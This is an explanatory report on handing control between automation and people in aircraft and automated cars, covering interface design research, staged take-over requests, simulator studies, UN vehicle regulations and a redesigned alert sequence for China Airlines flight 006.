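| Level | What the person needs to see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The automation's current correction and how much more it can apply | China Airlines flight 006, whose autopilot was close to its roll limit |
| Regulating | The active target and mode, and the measurement the automation is using | Turkish Airlines flight 1951, whose autothrottle was using a false height |
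| Monitoring | The plan and the assumptions behind it | The Boeing 737 whose computer still held the old cruise altitude |
| Targeting | Anything that threatens the overall goal | A closed lane that will make the driver miss the flight |

On flight 006, the control wheel showed the autopilot's correction but not its limit. A bar that fills as the correction approaches the limit would show both.

The bar should always be visible, because people can notice a slow trend only if they have seen the earlier values. Information about plans and goals can mostly stay in the background until something changes. Otherwise the display would become one more thing a busy person has to search.

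### The limits of the process and the reasoning of the automation

In the early 1990s, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen proposed ecological interface design, which displays the limits and physical relationships of the process itself. A conventional control panel shows each measurement separately and leaves operators to combine them. Suppose a tank receives 8 litres of water a second and releases 6. Its volume V should change at the rate

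dV/dt = inflow − outflow = 8 − 6 = 2 litres per second

An ecological display for a water tank might draw a line between the inflow and outflow readings and put the actual level beside it. The line's slope shows how fast the tank should be filling. If the line slopes but the level stays still, the water is going somewhere else or a gauge is wrong. The operator can see this without an alarm for that fault, so the display can reveal faults that its designers did not anticipate.

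Vicente and Rasmussen wanted such displays to support all three kinds of behaviour in Rasmussen's scheme. An operator can act directly on a familiar pattern, or use the display to reason when no procedure applies. In a 2002 review, Vicente found that ecological displays improved performance over existing industrial designs when people had to solve problems, but nobody had yet tested them with professionals in a full-fidelity simulator. The approach suits a process with known physical laws, such as a power plant, better than a busy street, where much depends on other people's decisions.

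Transparency means displaying the automation's reasoning, such as the data it is using, its goal and its next action. On flight 1951, the word "RETARD" named the autothrottle's mode but not the reason for it. A message that the autothrottle was reducing thrust because the aircraft was 8 feet below ground level would have been obviously wrong to a crew at 2,000 feet. Displaying the automation's confidence would not have helped, because the system treated the false reading as valid.

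Koen van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed experiments on transparency in 2022 and found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, generally without extra workload. The driving studies that Lu reviews had more mixed results. In one, by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), a symbol appeared when the situation was unclear, such as when the car ahead was driving between two lanes. When the automation then failed, drivers who had this symbol intervened with more time left before a collision. Other researchers used lights or spoken messages and also found that drivers were better prepared.

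Drivers busy with other tasks sometimes ignored continuous uncertainty displays. Tijerina and colleagues (2017) found a "cry wolf" effect, in which people stopped relying on notifications that often appeared when no response was necessary. Uncertainty displays therefore work best if they change rarely and for good reason. They also cannot show a failure that the automation has not detected.

### Fourteen rules for joint activity

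Designers also need advice that they can apply without reading decades of research. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, reviewed 120 articles and derived fourteen heuristics, or rules of thumb, grouped by what they help people and machines do together:

| Purpose | What a good design does |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Makes signals easy to identify and tell apart; arranges data so that events form visible patterns |
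| Making sense of them | Reflects the complexity and uncertainty of the real situation; shows current values alongside past and expected ones |
| Adapting | Interrupts no more forcefully than necessary; lets people take full control; lets them vary how much they do |
| Shifting perspective | Shows the big picture and the details together; makes it easy to move between views |
| Coordinating | Explains how the automation works in general; explains its current decision; shows its mode and what would change it; makes its next actions predictable; reveals when its view of the world is wrong |

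The last rule is the most demanding because it applies even when the automation has detected no problem. For example, mud on a self-driving car's sensors might make a clear road look full of obstacles. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend showing the automation's interpretation next to other information about the world, so a person can notice the mismatch.

For interruptions, they propose a scale of assertiveness. At the lowest level, a machine only displays information. At higher levels, it highlights something, recommends an action, interrupts the person's work or stops it completely, and at the highest level it takes control. They advise caution with the upper levels because a forceful but misleading message can seriously harm performance. A take-over request has to interrupt, but an earlier, gentler message may reduce how forceful it needs to be.

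Some of the heuristics can conflict. Showing all the details as well as the big picture can make an important signal harder to pick out, and the heuristics include no method for resolving such conflicts. The evidence for them is also limited. Eight practitioners used an early version to evaluate five designs, and another thirteen each used a revised version to evaluate two technologies. These evaluations helped improve the wording but did not test whether people detect failures sooner or recover better with designs that follow the heuristics. Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that the heuristics still need empirical testing.

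### Matching the message to the person's work

Even a clear message can be unhelpful if it concerns details the person has not been following. Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg's *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* uses the Joint Control Framework to address this problem in a design for future air traffic control. In their scenario, the automation keeps aircraft apart while the controller sets goals and coordinates with colleagues.

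Two aircraft are going to pass too close to each other. The most efficient solution is to turn one slightly right, but this would take it nearer to the neighbouring controller's airspace than the rules allow. A left turn is permitted but longer. The automation has no authority to request an exception from the neighbouring controller, so it has to consult its own controller.

In the proposed design, the automation asks the controller whether the aircraft may fly 1.7 nautical miles closer to the boundary than the rule allows, and adds that it has detected no conflicting traffic there. The controller only has to decide whether the exception is worth requesting. If the automation asked only whether to turn the aircraft left or right, the controller would have to look up both aircraft, work out what each turn would do and compare the results with the goals for the traffic.

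The automation chooses when to ask its question based on what the controller is doing. Suppose the aircraft must turn at 12:10. If the design guarantees the controller at least two minutes to reply, the question must appear by 12:08. The controller can also limit how early questions arrive, say to six minutes ahead, so it can't appear before 12:04. Within that window, the automation uses eye tracking and the controller's activity on the system to find a convenient moment. If it finds none, or the controller does not answer, it turns the aircraft left, which adds a few miles to the flight.

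This is a sensible way to ask for a decision, but Nylin and colleagues intend it only for non-critical situations. They scripted the automation's behaviour in a simulator and did not test the design with controllers. The statement that there is no conflicting traffic helps the controller only if it is correct. Controllers who are asked often could also start approving requests out of habit, as people do with coding agents.

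A person taking over from automation needs the details, but the message can start at the level where they have been working ("you may miss your flight because the lane ahead is closed") and then move down to the action they need to take now.

### Handing over in stages

A staged handover gives people time to re-engage before they have to act. Suppose the driver on the way to the airport is reading email in a level 3 car at 110 kilometres an hour, and the map shows roadworks two kilometres ahead, about 65 seconds away.

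| Stage | What happens in the car | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | A quiet message mentions the roadworks | The driver can finish the email |
| Request to monitor | A voice asks the driver to watch the road | The driver learns about the traffic while the car is still driving |
| Request to take over | The car asks the driver to take the wheel and shows which lane is closed | The driver knows what to do |
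| Overlap | The car keeps steering until the driver is steering steadily | There is no moment when nobody is in control |
| Confirmation | A sound and a symbol show that the driver has control | Neither expects the other to steer |
| Fallback | If the driver does not respond, the car slows down and stops | Safety does not depend on a reply |

Haptic shared control is one way to provide the overlap. Most experiments have tested only one or two of these stages.

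### Asking drivers to watch the road first

Lu tested the request to monitor with 41 people in a driving simulator in Munich, and analysed data from 38 of them. The drivers played games on a tablet while the car drove itself through a series of pedestrian crossings. In one session, the car asked them to monitor the road 12 seconds before each crossing. If pedestrians stepped out, it asked them to take over 7 seconds after the first request, leaving 5 seconds before a collision. In another session, the drivers received only the take-over request. In the final session, the car asked them to monitor the road but failed to request a take-over when pedestrians appeared.

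| Measure | Take-over request only | Both requests | Monitoring request only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road when the take-over request came | 15 of 67 cases | 61 of 68 cases | No request |
| Average time to start braking after pedestrians appeared | 2.30 s | 1.86 s | 2.37 s |
| Smallest time left before a collision, on average | 2.56 s | 2.83 s | 1.98 s |
| Workload (0–100) | 26.5 | 20.6 | Not compared |

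The monitoring request improved the take-over. Drivers braked 0.44 seconds earlier, enough to cut their speed by about another 13 kilometres an hour under hard braking. They also reported a lower workload, and 31 of the 38 preferred having both requests. They rarely overreacted, braking at only one of 114 crossings without pedestrians. But they braked about as hard as drivers who received only the take-over request, and rated the two systems equally easy to use.

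The final session exposed a weakness, because drivers saw the danger but waited for the car to respond, as other drivers had on the Volvo test track. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians even though their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. They told the experimenters that they had been expecting a take-over request. The other 35 braked about as late as drivers who had been playing a game until the take-over request, although this session always came last and practice should have made them faster.

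Lu suggests varying how often a take-over request follows a monitoring request, to discourage drivers from relying on it. The monitoring request could also give more information than "please monitor", for example that the car may not stop for pedestrians. The experiment tested neither idea. The monitoring request can rely on a map, so it does not depend on the cameras detecting a hazard. But pedestrians appeared at two of every five crossings in the main sessions. If they appeared at one in a hundred on real roads, drivers might soon ignore the request.

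### Sounds, vibrations and attention

A driver who is reading may miss a symbol on the dashboard. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies, found that people generally responded faster to take-over requests they could feel than to ones they could only see, especially when they were busy with another visual task. Combining vibration with other signals could make them faster still. Vibrations felt through the hands often worked better than those in the seat, though the results depended on the situation. For example, a driver holding a phone would not feel the steering wheel vibrate.

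The meta-analysis measured only response times. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) examined both the speed and quality of take-overs in a simulator experiment with 57 drivers. The drivers' situation awareness helped predict how soon they looked at the road and pressed the take-over button. But it added little to predictions of how well they took over once the model also included their spare capacity, meaning how far they felt their ability exceeded the task's demands.

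This suggests that an alert should bring back the driver's attention without adding much to their workload. But the measure of spare capacity relied partly on drivers' own ratings, and someone who had just struggled with a take-over might well report having had little to spare.

### How much time should the car offer?

Liang used the same experiment to design a time budget that adapts to the driver. It consists of a predicted take-over time plus a buffer, the time left for steering and braking after the driver has consciously resumed control. Drivers took over with a budget of seven seconds in nine combinations of traffic and mental task, then said how much more or less time they would have liked. From their answers, Liang proposed this rule:

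- If the predicted take-over time is three seconds or less, add 6.35 seconds.
- If it is longer, add 5.30 seconds.

A driver expected to need two seconds would get 8.35 seconds, and one expected to need four would get 9.30. But the rule has an odd jump in the middle. A predicted time of 3.0 seconds gives a budget of 9.35 seconds, while 3.1 gives only 8.40, so a slightly slower driver gets almost a second less. Liang also fitted a straight line to the preferences:

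preferred time budget = 6.14 + 0.86 × take-over time

This gives 8.7 seconds for a take-over time of 3.0 and 8.8 for 3.1, which seems a better basis for a design.

Liang found that take-overs were safest and most comfortable with buffers of five to six seconds. However, every driver had a seven-second budget, so a buffer that long means the driver took over within one to two seconds. The result may show that drivers who take over quickly also drive well, rather than that a longer buffer helps.

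The adaptive rule predicted drivers' preferences better than a fixed seven seconds did, with an average error 13 per cent smaller. The comparison is lenient because drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed budget of nine might also have done better. Nobody in the experiment drove with the adaptive budget. The adaptive budget remains a promising idea for events the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway, but Liang excludes sudden emergencies.

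### What happens under UN Regulation 157

Regulators have already turned part of the staged handover into law. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how a car with an automated lane-keeping system must return control to its driver. The original version, which took effect in January 2021 according to the United Nations treaty record, limited such systems to 60 kilometres an hour. The amended version allows up to 130. A handover works as follows:

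1. The driver switches the system on. The road must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.
2. The system issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a request to take over. The reason may be a planned event, such as a motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings.
3. The system keeps driving during the transition phase. The car switches off films, email and anything else on its built-in displays that is unrelated to driving. It also operates the wipers, lights and demisters that the driver will need.
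4. The driver takes over. The driver can also override the system at any other time.
5. If the driver does not respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It may begin this no sooner than ten seconds after the start of the demand, unless there is a severe failure. The car slows down and stops in its lane or, if it can change lanes safely, somewhere better, such as the hard shoulder.

If a collision becomes imminent, the system must brake or swerve by itself, so the regulation does not rely on a fast human response. Ten seconds is also longer than most experiments give drivers to take over, although at 130 kilometres an hour the car covers about 360 metres in that time.

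Stopping can be dangerous, for example in a tunnel, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Some small aircraft can land themselves if the pilot is incapacitated, but this takes minutes and works only if the aircraft is still controllable.

### Rules and cars in late 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) identifies the regulation as UN Regulation 185 and lists cars, buses and lorries among the vehicles it covers. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the regulation does not cover assisted driving. Systems that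 assist a driver who remains in charge come under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which the Official Journal of the European Union lists as in force.

Mercedes and BMW, which had both pursued level 3, have given it up for now, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, while their assistance systems do more and more of the driving. Mercedes is introducing hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 kilometres an hour in Germany at the end of 2026 and in the United States during 2027. Drivers must always be ready to take over, according to Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*. BMW's updated system for city and country roads, due in Germany from 2027, is also level 2, according to Chilton (2026), in *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year*.

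Drivers of these cars cannot count on ten seconds' notice. They are in effect under a permanent request to monitor, and Lu's final session shows how that can go wrong. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) describes a system that drivers can nudge through awkward situations. This lets them correct the car early without a complete handover, and may keep them more involved.

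### A redesigned handover for an autopilot near its roll limit

China Airlines flight 006 can serve as a test case for a staged handover in an aircraft. The table shows the autopilot's correction as a share of its 23-degree limit. The thresholds are illustrative, and the times for each stage are approximate, interpolated linearly between the recorded wheel positions.

| Stage | Time and correction | What appears | Why |
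|---|---|---|---|
| Normal display | 10:12:30, 30% of the limit | A bar beside the airspeed shows the correction and its limit | The captain was watching the airspeed |
| Early warning | About 10:12:44, 50% | A soft tone, and "Autopilot correcting left; engine 4 thrust low" | It connects the correction with its likely cause |
| Request to monitor | About 10:13:02, 75% | A voice says "Monitor roll"; the display asks for hands on the wheel and feet on the rudder pedals | The pilot can feel how far the wheel has turned |
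| Request to take over | About 10:13:18, 90% | A voice says "Take over roll"; the display shows "Add left rudder" and the wheel angle to hold | The autopilot cannot move the rudder, and still has some authority left |
| Overlap | While the pilot adds rudder | The bar shrinks as the autopilot needs less correction | The pilot can see the rudder working before the autopilot lets go |
| Confirmation | Once the pilot is holding the wings level | "Pilot has roll" appears, and the other pilot repeats it aloud | Both pilots know who is flying |

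The request to take over would have come about 25 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit, and a minute and a half before the captain disconnected it. If he had applied enough rudder, he would no longer have needed a large wheel correction, so disconnecting the autopilot would have been much less dangerous.

The bar shows how much authority the autopilot has left rather than a countdown, which could mislead. At 10:13:10, a forecast based on the previous 40 seconds would have predicted that the autopilot would reach its limit in about nine seconds, but it took 33. Turbulence could also push the correction past a threshold briefly. Each message should therefore wait until the correction has stayed there for a few seconds, because crews would learn to ignore the warnings if too many were false.

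If neither pilot responds, the autopilot should keep applying its full correction while the alarm grows louder. It could also preserve speed by descending gently towards 37,000 feet, where the aircraft could fly on three engines. Descending without clearance risks a conflict with other traffic, so the aircraft would have to alert air traffic control automatically. The descent would only give the crew more time, because the thrust would still be uneven and a pilot would still have to use the rudder.
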